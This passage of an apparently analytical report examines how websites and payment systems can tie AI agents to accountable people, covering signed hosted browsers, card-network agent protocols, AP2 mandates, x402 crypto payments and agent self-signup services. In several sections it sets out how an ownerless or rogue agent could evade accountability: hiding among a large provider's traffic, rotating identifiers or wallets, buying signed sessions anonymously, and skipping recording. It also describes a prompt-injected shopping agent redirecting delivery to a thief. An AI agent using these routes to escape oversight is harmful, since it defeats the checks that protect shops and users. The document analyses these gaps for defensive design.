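Browserbase tells customers that, with these signatures, their sessions "can prove they are legitimate user-authorized agents". AWS claims only that a website can confirm that a request came from AgentCore. AWS's claim is more accurate, because a signature doesn't show what the user authorised. Browserbase says Fingerprint also recognises its agents as "authorized", but Fingerprint can't tell from the shared signature whether a particular agent has a user at all.

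The signature can still get an agent into a website. AWS (2025) announced on 21 November that its firewall, which website owners use to filter visitors, now automatically allows verified AI agent traffic. An owner who uses it might therefore admit all of a provider's customers without considering any of them individually. Cloudflare, which no longer admits Verified bots automatically, gives its own Browser Rendering the lowest possible bot score, 1, despite the valid signature. A website that blocks visitors with low scores and makes no exception for signed agents will keep it out.

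### Twenty bad sessions in ten thousand

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 signed sessions a day from one provider. Agents are shopping for real customers in 9,980 of them, while a rogue agent is trying stolen passwords in the other 20. If the shop blocks the provider's key, it stops the rogue agent but also turns away the 9,980 legitimate sessions.

If each legitimate session earns the shop $1 on average, blocking the key costs $9,980 a day. The shop would come out ahead only if each abusive session did more than $499 of damage. The other customers' trade protects a rogue agent that does less damage than that. If each of the provider's customers had a separate identifier, the shop could block only the 20 abusive sessions, which would be worthwhile even if they did very little damage.

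Rogue agents are harder to block on a large provider than on a small one. If the same 20 abusive sessions came from a provider that sent only 100 sessions a day, the shop would lose $80 by blocking the key, and the break-even damage would fall to $4 per abusive session. To avoid being blocked, a rogue agent should therefore choose a popular provider with mostly respectable customers.

Without blocking the key, the shop can also let signed agents view products but not log in, or suspend a shop account that an agent has misused. These measures help least at sign-up, because a new account has no history and the shop can't tell from the shared key who is opening it.

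### An identifier for each customer

AWS plans to replace its shared key with a separate key for each AgentCore customer once the signing standard is final. Cloudflare and other firms that protect websites could then tell those customers apart instead of treating AgentCore as "a monolith", according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025).

A website could use those keys to write much narrower rules. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* gives the example of a financial company, FinCo, whose agents use its suppliers' websites. FinCo tells the suppliers where to find its keys. A supplier can then allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts, and block every other signed agent. An ownerless agent that rented the same browser would not benefit from FinCo's reputation.

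A few services already have their own identities. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which inspects web addresses, runs on Browser Rendering but signs with a different key. Cloudflare also lists a streaming business that is a Kernel customer and has its own key directory. The directory's address is on a hosting company's domain and includes the word "staging", which developers use for test versions of a site. A website owner who saw only that address would learn little about the business behind it. Cloudflare describes keys as a pseudonymous form of identity.

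Customer identifiers would have another weakness, because a blocked customer might open a new account and get a new identifier. If the rogue agent in the shop's example used a new identifier for each of its 20 sessions, the shop would always be blocking one that the agent had finished with. The shop could restrict customers it hasn't seen before, at least until they have behaved well for some time, but this would also inconvenience honest newcomers.

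The other weakness is that the provider's customer is often not the agent's user. Browserbase lets companies build their own products on its browsers, so one customer might be a shopping app with thousands of users. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 sessions come from such an app, and one of its users is responsible for all 20 abusive ones. If the shop blocks the app's identifier, it still loses 5,980 legitimate sessions.

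Cloudflare stresses that AgentCore's separate keys would not identify individual users, which protects privacy but leaves websites unable to single out a rogue user. A provider or app could give each user a different code for each website. A website could then recognise a returning troublemaker, but two websites couldn't compare codes to track the same person. The app would have to manage the codes, though, and websites would have to trust it not to give a banned user a new one.

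### What do providers ask of a new customer?

Browserbase asks ordinary account holders for fairly basic details. Under its *Terms of Use* (2025), customers may have to provide contact information, and they can use a Google or GitHub login for some features. They must promise that their information is accurate, and that they are old enough to make a contract or have permission to bind an organisation. The personal data listed in Browserbase's *Privacy Policy* (2024) includes names, email addresses, IP addresses and billing details, but not passports or other identity documents.

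A customer who pays in cryptocurrency can skip even this. Browserbase accepts USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, through a payment system called x402, and tells these customers they need "No account or identity". A rival, Browser Use, offers the same option and tells customers in *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto* that their wallet is their account. Browserbase says an agent can find its service, pay for a browser and submit forms on websites without human approval.

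An ownerless agent couldn't truthfully promise that it was an adult or represented a company, but Browserbase can't tell from a wallet payment whether such a promise is true.

An x402 customer gets Browserbase's "Verified" browser, which the company's bot-protection partners recognise, only if the agent shows that it controls a wallet registered by a human. That person must first have passed a check with the Orb, a device that scans people's eyes. If the proof is missing or invalid, Browserbase still supplies a standard browser.

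This distinction is sensible, but Browserbase checks the proof only when the session starts, and any agent with the wallet's private key can produce it. The registered person might have sold the key or lost control of the agent. Browserbase also doesn't pass the proof on to websites, so they can't tell a Verified session bought this way from one that came with an ordinary plan.

An ownerless agent may be able to get a signature more cheaply from Anchor Browser, which charges 0.50 USDC for a session through x402. Raman writes that "every Anchor session" signs its traffic with the company's key. If that includes sessions bought through x402, 50 cents buys a valid signature from a company that Cloudflare has recognised. Websites could still refuse the signed traffic, as many banks presumably would.

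Providers can check their customers more strictly. Scrapfly, which sells web automation, applies a know-your-customer (KYC) policy to every customer. It verifies their information automatically, and then staff review what they plan to do. It also watches for misuse, and can slow or block a customer's access to a particular website before suspending the account. These checks take time and money, so a provider that wants agents to sign up in seconds has a reason to avoid them.

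### Forbidden uses and complaints

Browserbase forbids customers to break the law, exploit children, send spam or impersonate other people. It also broadly bans conduct that interferes with anyone's use of its platform or that it thinks may harm its users. The more technical prohibitions, such as those against viruses and denial-of-service attacks, mainly protect Browserbase's own systems. Its documentation only recommends, as good practice, that customers check the terms of service and robots.txt of the websites they visit.

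Browserbase's terms prohibit "any robot, spider, or other automatic device" from accessing the platform for any purpose. Such clauses are common in website terms, but this one is odd for a company that invites agents to buy its browsers. It was probably carried over from an old legal template rather than written to reflect Browserbase's policy.

Browserbase's terms allow it to suspend a customer for any reason or none and to report illegal use to the police, but it accepts no responsibility to anyone for whether it does either. A shop that complains about a Browserbase customer therefore has no promise of action. By contrast, in its *Usage Restrictions*, Browse AI, another automation service, gives the public an email address for reporting abuse and promises to investigate.

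A signature at least lets the shop see which provider to complain to. Cloudflare requires the operator of a Verified bot to supply a contact method for technical faults, but a shop could also use it to report an attack. If the shop sends the request's time and signature, the provider may be able to find the session in its logs and identify the customer.

### Signed identity and human-looking browsers from the same company

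Browserbase also sells features that make automation look human. It offers household internet connections and realistic browser fingerprints, and it solves CAPTCHAs by default in every session. In *Showing up on the web with agent identity*, the company says that "identity" is a more accurate term for what it used to call "stealth". It argues that most of its customers do legitimate work but get blocked because websites can't tell them from malicious visitors.

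This is partly true, since a company that tests its own website with an automated browser isn't deceiving anybody. Browserbase can also fairly argue that its Verified browser isn't a form of evasion, because bot-protection companies have agreed to recognise it. But website owners who haven't agreed to anything still set up their CAPTCHAs to stop software. AWS criticises providers that solve CAPTCHAs automatically for bypassing controls that owners intended, though it has a commercial interest too, since it promotes signing as the alternative.

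Banning a signature is less effective when customers can also browse without one. If a shop blocks Browserbase's key, a determined Browserbase customer can try again unsigned, from what looks like a home connection, and the shop may not know which provider to contact. AWS has a milder version of this problem, because signing there is off unless the customer turns it on. Anchor signs every session, which is better for websites in this respect.

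### Cover for the agent, an off switch for the provider

An ownerless agent could run a free browser on its own rented server, but it would then not benefit from a hosted browser provider's reputation. If it rents a hosted browser instead, it can hide among thousands of legitimate sessions, but all its browsing goes through a company that can watch it and stop it.

That company can see patterns that no single website can. A shop might notice one failed login and think nothing of it. The provider could see that the same customer had failed to log in at 300 shops within an hour. It would have to look, however, and some of the most useful evidence may not exist. Browserbase can record a session's clicks, keystrokes and page views, and it keeps recordings for 30 days, but it describes recording as a feature that the customer chooses to use. A cautious thief would leave it off. (The company that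 supplies the agent's language model may have logs of its own.)

Providers have a reason to look for rogue agents, because their legitimate customers suffer if websites stop accepting the shared key. The threat of a block puts less pressure on a large provider than on a small one, because few shops would give up 9,980 good sessions to stop 20 bad ones. Cloudflare can apply more pressure than a single shop, because it can remove the provider from its list.

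If a provider decides to act against a rogue agent that has an owner, the billing records help to find the owner. A card payment is linked to a billing address, which the police can request. An ownerless agent that pays from its own wallet leaves no such trail to a person. The provider can still end the session and refuse that wallet, but the agent can start a new session by paying another 50 cents from a different wallet.

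## Can a payment credential tie an agent to an accountable person?

A payment card can usually tie an agent to a person, because a bank has checked who holds the account. But the card only identifies who gets the bill, not whether the agent is doing what that person asked. Card networks and AI companies have built schemes that add a record of the customer's permission, which could prevent many bad purchases. These schemes do less to keep ownerless agents off websites, because an agent can do a lot online without paying.

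### Why a card carries identity

An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, but somebody has to pass a bank's KYC checks to get a new card. A shop asks the bank to approve the payment and relies on the answer instead of repeating those checks.

The bank can also cancel the card so that it no longer works at any shop, whereas a shop that blocks an agent protects only itself. Under the card networks' rules, if a customer disputes a payment, her bank may take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback.

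These protections centre on the account holder, who may not be the one shopping. The documentation for AP2, a payment protocol Google announced in September 2025, points out that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy running shoes for at most $150. If it bought a $400 pair instead, the bank would still see a valid card with enough credit, because the $150 limit exists only in her conversation with the agent.

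### Visa and Mastercard begin by vetting the agent

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025, according to KYE Protocol's *Agent purchasing*. Agents need Visa's approval to take part. Finextra's *Deep Dive* describes a vetting programme, after which the agent gets its own cryptographic key and a place in Visa's registry. The agent then signs its requests to shops, much as under Web Bot Auth.

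When the agent goes to buy the $120 shoes, it can send the shop three kinds of information, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*:

- **Agent intent** indicates that this is a trusted agent that wants product details or wants to buy.
- **Consumer recognition** shows whether the customer already has an account with the shop.
- **Payment information** is optional and helps to complete the checkout.

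The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls this the merchant's primary task. "Intent" here means the agent's declared purpose, so an agent that had misunderstood the customer and was about to buy her the wrong shoes could send the same signal as one that had understood her.

Her $150 limit belongs to another part of Visa's system. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Visa's Birwadker describes a "root of trust" that links an authenticated customer to the agent, the card credential it uses and the limits of its authority. *Own browser verification*, a guide from the payment software company Basis Theory, shows part of how a customer sets those limits. She goes to a screen run by the card provider, which displays the prompt "Add Allowance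 to Example Agent". The agent's developer supplies the name on that screen, which can be 1 to 60 characters long, so the name alone is poor evidence of which agent she is authorising.

The customer has some control over what the shop learns about her. In PYMNTS's *Visa Turns Tokens Into the Trust Layer for Agentic AI*, a Visa executive gave the example of someone who shops as a guest at one store but lets another see her purchase history. The protocol only carries information. It "does not move money", according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, so the shop still has to charge the card in the usual way.

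Under its *Agentic commerce framework*, Mastercard also registers and verifies each agent before it may transact on the network. The agent then pays with an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number. According to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, the token is tied to one agent and has limits for each session and each shop. A different agent that obtained the token shouldn't be able to spend with it.

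Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, a record of what the customer authorised, which it developed with Google. If she is present, the record confirms that she approved the cart. If she leaves the agent to shop alone, the shop gets enough information to decide whether to ask her to confirm, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. Whether anyone has to approve the $120 order may therefore depend on how cautious the shop is.

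### Google's mandates

Google's protocol, AP2, places less trust in agents. Its design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious text on a web page or in an email takes over an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the customer's own. AP2 limits what an agent can buy instead of vetting the agent, though shops may choose to work only with agents they trust.

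AP2 sets an agent's limits in mandates, which are signed records of what the customer allowed. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for how agents and shops exchange orders, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

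If the customer wants the agent to buy the shoes while she is away, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions but don't yet refer to a particular order. They might allow one pair of shoes from a list of acceptable models, at one named shop, for up to $150.
2. The customer reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
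3. The software behind that screen signs the mandates. It includes the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
4. The agent finds the $120 pair, and the shop sends a signed statement of the order.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this order and presents them together with the open ones.
6. A credential provider, such as the customer's digital wallet, checks that $120 is within the $150 limit and releases a payment token for this purchase.
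7. The shop checks that the shoes are on the approved list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and both send back signed receipts.

If the customer stays at her screen, she can approve the finished $120 order herself. If she has left, a shop that doubts whether it can meet her conditions can require her to come back and confirm the order.

The signature in step 3 can come from the customer or from the company that provides the agent. In one version of AP2, the customer approves the purchase by signing with a digital credential from her bank or another issuer. In the other, the company shows her the approval screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler, but the shop then has only the company's word that she agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep that key away from the agent, which could otherwise approve its own purchases.

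AP2 is designed to give the merchant as little information as possible. In one of its examples, the merchant learns the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier, but not the cardholder's name. A merchant that ships goods still needs a delivery address.

The agent might also try to use the same open mandates for two orders of $120. Each is within the $150 limit, but together they cost $240. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells agents not to present another open mandate until they have a receipt rejecting the previous one. A hijacked agent might ignore this instruction, so AP2 also calls for ordinary code to guard the agent's signing key. The payment companies are better placed to stop a second order, but AP2 says only that they "may" reject overlapping mandates.

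The documentation is also inconsistent about the spending limit. It defines the field as a whole number of cents, so $150 should be 15000, but the example beside it gives limits of 10.00 and 100.50. If a shop and a wallet interpret the field differently, their limits could differ by a factor of 100.

### OpenAI and Stripe's token for one checkout

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, keeps the customer closer to the purchase. She selects the shoes in ChatGPT and checks out with a saved card. OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, receives a token in return, and passes it to the shop. The agent never receives the card number, according to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*.

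OpenAI attaches an allowance to the card details. The fields in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* limit the token to one use in one checkout session at one shop, and set a maximum amount and an expiry time. The request must also include at least one risk signal to help the processor spot fraud.

According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the maximum based on what the customer has selected. For the $120 shoes, the maximum should therefore be close to $120, so the shop couldn't use the token to charge her the full $150. This limit is tighter than an open mandate's, but it works only because she has already chosen the shoes.

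The processor signs the token, but the customer doesn't sign anything the shop could check later. If she says she never chose those shoes, the main evidence against her is OpenAI's account of what she did in ChatGPT. Sources also differ on whether OpenAI has to sign its request to the processor. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* includes a signature in the tests partners must pass before launch, while xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* reports that the protocol has no binding rules on signing requests. Both can be right if OpenAI requires more of its partners than the protocol does.

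| Scheme | Who vets the agent | What has a signature | What the shop learns about the customer | Must a person approve the $120 order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent's request, with the agent's key | Whether she has an account there, and anything else she agrees to share | She can set an allowance in advance |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | A record of what she authorised | What she authorised | Yes if she is present; otherwise the shop may ask her |
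| AP2 | Nobody, unless the shop adds its own rule | The limits, with her key or the agent provider's; the order, with the shop's key and then the agent's or hers | That she approved the goods, and a few card details | She approves either the order or the limits |
| OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol | The platform runs its own agent | The payment token, with the processor's key | Her delivery details, with a token in place of the card number | Yes, she checks out in ChatGPT |

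### How much are shops using them?

The payment companies have published far more about their partners than about purchases by agents. Forkast counts 12 partners for Visa's protocol, including Shopify, Stripe and the payment company Adyen. Eco reports that Mastercard extended Agent Pay to all its American cardholders in November 2025, but this means only that cardholders can use it. According to KYE Protocol, Santander and Mastercard ran an agent's payment through the bank's live systems, and both companies called it a pilot, not a commercial rollout.

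A further obstacle for AP2 is that its mandates take effect only where both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, where work on it continues. The schemes may become more compatible. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2 and published it for anyone to use. Forkast describes an initiative to align Visa's and Mastercard's schemes with one from the payment company Ant International, so that they verify agents and trace operators in similar ways.

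For now, an agent can shop without providing a mandate or an agent's signature. When Meta's Muse pays with a single-use card number on a shop's ordinary website, the shop gets a card payment that looks much like any other.

### KYAPay: identity and payment in one token

Skyfire, a company that builds payment tools for agents, wants agents to be able to prove whom they work for even when they aren't buying anything. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) describes a signed token that names the person or organisation behind an agent, the platform that runs it and the agent itself. Another token carries the payment, and a combined version does both. The issuer must verify the identity of the person or business before signing, and the draft rules out anonymous payment.

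The token would give each user a separate code, which shared hosted browsers don't do. The code stays the same each time a customer returns to the same shop through the same platform and agent. Other shops see different codes, and they can't link them without the issuer's help.

The issuer checked a person at some point, but that person may be asleep when the agent uses the token, so Agarwal and Jones go too far in calling it "a strong signal of human presence". The example tokens in an earlier draft, *KYAPay Profile* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), were valid for 366 days. In one of them, the issuer had verified the company that ran the agent but had marked the customer, Mary Jane Doe, as unverified. A shop that checked only the issuer's signature could easily have missed this. The November version fixes this by requiring issuers to verify everyone first, and adds a section on how long tokens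 should last.

Skyfire has pointed to some early live uses, but KYAPay is a proposal by two individuals that the IETF hasn't adopted. It defines the token but not the procedures websites would follow to accept one, which it leaves to later work.

### Could an ownerless agent get a credential?

An ownerless agent can't honestly pass a bank's identity check, because there is no legal person for the bank to check. The agent could try to work through an approved agent service, but it would still need something to pay with. If a shop requires a card-based credential, the agent has to use one that belongs to somebody else.

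Suppose an operator loses control of an agent that still has her card number. The card continues to work at any shop that accepts it, but she gets the bills and can ask her bank to cancel it. A mandate could cut the agent off sooner. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the task requires, and the mandate in its shoe example expires after an hour. After that, the agent can't buy anything until a person approves a new one. But AP2 also allows recurring payments, and one example permits a payment each month for up to 12 months. An agent with a mandate like that for its server could keep paying the rent for most of a year unless the operator noticed the charges.

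Under AP2, a thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. Mastercard's tokens have a similar restriction. A stolen card number is much easier to use, because ordinary checkout pages accept it from anyone who has the right details. The cardholder will probably notice the fraud, and the bank may too.

Somebody could pass the identity check for a payment card and then let an agent use the card for a fee. Criminals already recruit people to lend out bank accounts in this way. The bank would have a real person's name, but that person might not know what the agent was doing or be able to control it. Investigators would still have someone to question, and the bank could still cancel the card.

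KYAPay doesn't solve this last problem, because an issuer can verify that Mary Jane Doe exists without learning whether she still directs the agent. A mandate is also no better as evidence of identity than the payment method behind it. AP2 works with any payment method, and its sample programs include one for x402, the cryptocurrency system that some hosted browsers accept. A shop that took a mandate with a payment from an anonymous wallet might have a good record of what someone authorized without knowing who that person is.

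These obstacles are still harder to get past than a request signature, which an ownerless agent can produce with a key it made itself. A shop that accepted agents' orders only with a card-based credential would exclude any agent that had no card to use. As with signatures, though, the rule works only if the shop can recognise agents that use its ordinary checkout.

### What a valid payment leaves out

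Even when a real customer has authorised the payment, the agent may not be obeying her. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks the agent that is buying the $120 shoes. AP2 limits the damage, since the agent can't spend more than $150 or buy from a shop she didn't approve. But version 0.2 has no standard condition for the delivery address, so the hijacked agent could order the right shoes from an approved shop at the right price and have them sent to a thief. The customer might spot the address if she approves the finished order herself, but if she is away, the shop or the bank has to notice it. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so this gap should be fairly easy to close.

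A payment check is harder to extend to things that cost nothing. An ownerless agent might sign up for an email address, a social media profile or a free software trial, or change the settings on an account it already controls. None of these involves a purchase, so a card network would have nothing to approve. Concordium's *Visa, Mastercard and Experian Built Agent Trust at the Payment Layer* makes the same objection, noting that each of these companies verifies people for the moment of payment. The objection is sound, although Concordium sells a rival identity system.

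A website could require a card for a free account, as many free trials do. This would deter some ownerless agents, but it would also turn away people who have no card or don't want to share card details. With KYAPay, an agent can instead exchange its identity token for access to an account without paying. The token would show that an issuer had verified somebody, which is more than most free services require of their human users. Few sites seem likely to require it of agents while anybody can still sign up through the ordinary form with an email address.

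### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

AP2 lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the bank and the payment companies as parties that could be accountable for a bad purchase, but doesn't specify which one is. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps the card networks set their own rules, and handling disputes is outside its scope. For now, accountability depends mostly on card law written with human shoppers in mind, and on what went wrong.

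**The agent spends $400 despite the $150 limit.** With an ordinary credit card, the customer may have to pay because, on Goodwin's analysis, the agent arguably had apparent authority to act for her. With a mandate, the credential provider should reject the payment, because AP2 requires it to check the limit. If the payment goes through anyway, the bank will find it hard to argue that she appeared to allow $400 when the payment companies had a signed limit of $150.

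That still doesn't settle who pays in her place. The shop may never have seen the $150 limit, which is in the payment mandate, but the wallet and the processor both had a duty to check it. AP2 doesn't divide the loss between them. If she paid by debit card, the uncertainty over the 1978 statute and the banks' new terms makes the question harder to settle.

**The agent stays within the limit but buys badly.** It might pay $149 for a pair of shoes that other shops sell for $90. She approved the model, the shop and the price range, so she has little basis for disputing the charge, though she may be able to return the shoes under the shop's normal policy. Here the signed record mainly helps the shop. A Fiserv executive welcomed Mastercard's Verifiable Intent partly because it would help merchants "strengthen dispute outcomes", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify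 AI Agent Transactions*.

**The mandate itself can be wrong.** The agent drafts the conditions that the customer approves. If it writes $1,500 instead of $150 and she approves without reading closely, her signature covers the larger amount. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she approves. This gives her a fair chance to catch the mistake, but people often miss errors in what they agree to. A court or a card network would then have to decide whether her signature outweighs her original instructions to the agent, which the mandate doesn't include.

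**Someone else used her credential.** This is the most familiar case, since the law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised payments. But she may find it harder to prove that a payment was unauthorised if a mandate appears to show her approval. If the agent's provider signed the mandate for her, she may have to show that the provider's system failed.

A shared record should at least make these disputes easier to investigate. Under Mastercard's scheme, the customer, their bank, the merchant and the network can all check the same record to see whether the agent kept to its limits, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*. AP2 is less helpful to the customer because it relies on the shopping agent or the merchant to supply the checkout mandate, and either might be at fault. It also has no rule on how long they must keep the mandate.

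OpenAI is the clearest about its own position. Its specification leaves refunds, chargebacks and compliance to the merchant and its payment processor, and states that OpenAI "is not the merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale. Suppose ChatGPT describes the $120 shoes as waterproof when the shop never claimed they were. If the customer disputes the payment and wins, the shop loses the $120. To recover it, the shop would have to use any remedy in its contract with OpenAI, or sue.

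## Which services can an agent join or pay without a person?

An agent can open a few kinds of account by itself, but these accounts usually expire or stay restricted unless a person claims them. Paying is easier. To pay by x402, the cryptocurrency system that some hosted browsers accept, an agent needs only a wallet with money in it, and nobody has to check who owns it.

Companies that sell to agents have deliberately dropped the assumption that every user is human. Many still want to link the agent to a legally recognised person or organisation, which is called identity binding. Others leave this to another company or do without it.

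### Mailboxes and phone numbers

Many websites email a confirmation code to new customers, so an agent needs a mailbox to sign up by itself. AgentMail rents mailboxes to agents without CAPTCHAs or phone checks. It tells customers that it expects automated use, so sending 100 emails at 3 a.m. wouldn't look suspicious.

According to AgentMail's *Agent Onboarding*, an agent can sign up with or without naming the person it works for. If it names nobody, its mailbox can only receive email. If it gives a person's email address, it can send 10 emails a day, all to that person. The person can lift this restriction by claiming the account or giving the agent a six-digit code AgentMail emails them. The agent can then send 100 emails a day, but to no more than 10 different recipients in the first week. The guide explains how a person takes over the account, but not when AgentMail may suspend it.

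Kim goes too far in *agent.email* by arguing that "there's no risk in letting agents self-register" because an unclaimed agent can email only its human. That limit protects strangers from spam, but an unclaimed mailbox can still receive codes from other websites, many of which treat a working email address as a sign that a person has signed up. Kim lists signing up for services among the uses of an agent's inbox. A website that objects can check for agentmail.to addresses, since an agent that signs itself up starts without a custom domain.

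Inkbox offers agents phone numbers as well as mailboxes. An agent can register without an existing account. In Inkbox's example, it gives a person's email address and a note telling that person what it has done. Inkbox blocks texts to anyone who hasn't first texted START to one of the customer's numbers, and each number has a texting cap. Customers can get a different cap, set by the phone carriers, if they register their own brand and messaging campaign.

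### Accounts at cloud and software companies

On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts, which let an agent publish a website or a small program without logging in. The agent runs a command, and Cloudflare creates the account and returns a link for claiming it. A person who opens the link within 60 minutes and signs in can keep the account. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything the agent published there.

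Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists the other limits, such as one database of up to 100 MB. Cloudflare requires a proof of work instead of a CAPTCHA. The agent's computer has to complete a calculation that takes a little processing time for one account but a lot for thousands. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create accounts. These checks make abuse harder without requiring a human, but they don't reveal who sent the agent. The agent also accepts Cloudflare's terms of service by continuing.

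Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that agents increasingly work in the background with nobody watching. A sign-up step that needs a browser stops such an agent, which "may choose to deploy elsewhere", so Cloudflare has a commercial reason to remove the step. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) views the design favourably, noting that it keeps a clear handover to a human owner and limits the risk from abandoned projects.

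An agent can also get a permanent Cloudflare account, but somebody has to vouch for its user. Under an arrangement Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April, the user signs in to the payment company Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and gives the agent access. The agent can then buy a web domain or start a subscription. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, and Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit.

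Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to do what Stripe does. The identity binding is then only as reliable as that platform's own checks, and Cloudflare's announcement sets no minimum standard for them.

WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, lets each company choose how agents may register. According to its *Agent Registration*, a company can accept anonymous agents, which get a credential immediately. WorkOS advises giving them only enough permissions to explore the service. The company can instead require a user, who opens a link from the agent, signs in and gives the agent the short code shown. The agent's access token then identifies both the agent and the user who authorised it, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends.

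WorkOS also supports revoking a registration. But a company that validates access tokens on its own servers, without checking with WorkOS, may not notice the revocation until the token expires.

Agents register by following instructions in a file called auth.md. The format also lets a trusted provider vouch for the user at registration, according to an analysis by NHI Mgmt Group. The group advises companies to decide in advance how much assurance they need before giving an agent lasting access.

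### How an x402 payment works

x402 takes its name from an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed it and has since handed it to a foundation with forty founding members. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. According to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the purchase goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
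2. **Price quote.** The server replies with the 402 code and its payment terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. **Signed payment.** The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent, usually in USDC. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. **Verification and settlement.** The seller checks the signature and has the transfer recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Most sellers leave this to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain work for them.
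5. **Delivery.** The server sends the forecast and a record of the payment.

The signature covers the amount, the recipient and the expiry time, so the facilitator can't change them. The payment settles in about a second. Unlike a card payment, it can't be reversed, so Coinbase advises buyers to set spending limits.

The agent never opens an account with the seller. According to x402's documentation, the wallet address also identifies the buyer. A seller can therefore recognise a returning wallet, but one person can have many wallets, and a wallet need not belong to a person.

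### Where could somebody check who is paying?

The wallet provider has the first opportunity to require a person. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a wallet for agents that has spending caps and requires the user to sign in with a code sent by email. Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet* instructs an agent to sign in by itself if it has access to email, and otherwise to ask its human for the code.

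Circle, which issues USDC and has its own agent wallet, gives the opposite advice. It warns customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the emailed code can log in to the wallet and change its spending limits. Circle's advice is safer, since a spending limit does little to restrict an agent that can raise it. In both cases, the code proves only that a person or program can read the mailbox.

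An identity check could also happen when money enters the wallet. If a customer buys USDC from an exchange that verifies identities, the exchange knows who bought it, but not who controls the agent later. But the money can also come from another wallet or from selling services to other agents.

The facilitator can also block a payment. Before settling one, Coinbase's facilitator checks the payer's and recipient's addresses against US sanctions lists and looks for signs of risky transactions. This can stop a flagged wallet, but it isn't KYC, because Coinbase doesn't have to learn the payer's name. In its *FAQ*, Coinbase expected some businesses to run private facilitators with their own KYC checks. x402 doesn't require these checks, and Cloudflare describes the facilitator itself as optional.

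Finally, the seller could ask for proof of identity before delivering. Checking it would cost far more than a one-cent forecast is worth, and the seller has already been paid. A seller of servers or hosted browsers has much more reason to ask, because a customer can use these to harm other people.

### A forum and a marketplace for agents

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, allows only agents to post, though people may watch. According to Wikipedia's *Moltbook*, the forum couldn't at first check that its posters were agents, and in February it added a "reverse CAPTCHA" to filter out humans.

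Moltbook still requires a person behind each agent. An owner admits an agent by posting a "claim" on the social network X, which links the agent to an X account. This is weak evidence of legal identity, but it gives the forum someone to associate with the agent. Meta bought Moltbook in March (DW, 2026). In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a Meta executive praised Moltbook's way for agents to verify their identity and connect "on their human's behalf". Days later, Moltbook changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

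Coinbase's Bazaar is a catalogue where agents can find services that accept x402 payments. Agents can search it without logging in. Sellers don't fill in a registration form, because Coinbase lists a service automatically after the service receives a payment through Coinbase's facilitator. However, sellers need a key from Coinbase's developer platform to connect to that facilitator. Coinbase has no procedure for delisting a service, though services that stop responding become inactive. Coinbase says the Bazaar is not an endorsement of the services it lists.

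The catalogue is smaller than it looks. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, the main blockchain for x402. The listings shared 811 payment addresses, of which only 249 had ever earned $10 or more. An agent would probably struggle to support itself by selling there.

### Who vouches for the agent

Some companies appear twice in the table because they let an agent start without a person but require one for fuller access.

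| Identity binding | Service | Who vouches for the agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | AgentMail, with sending unlocked | A person who confirms a code or claims the account | 100 emails a day, with few recipients at first |
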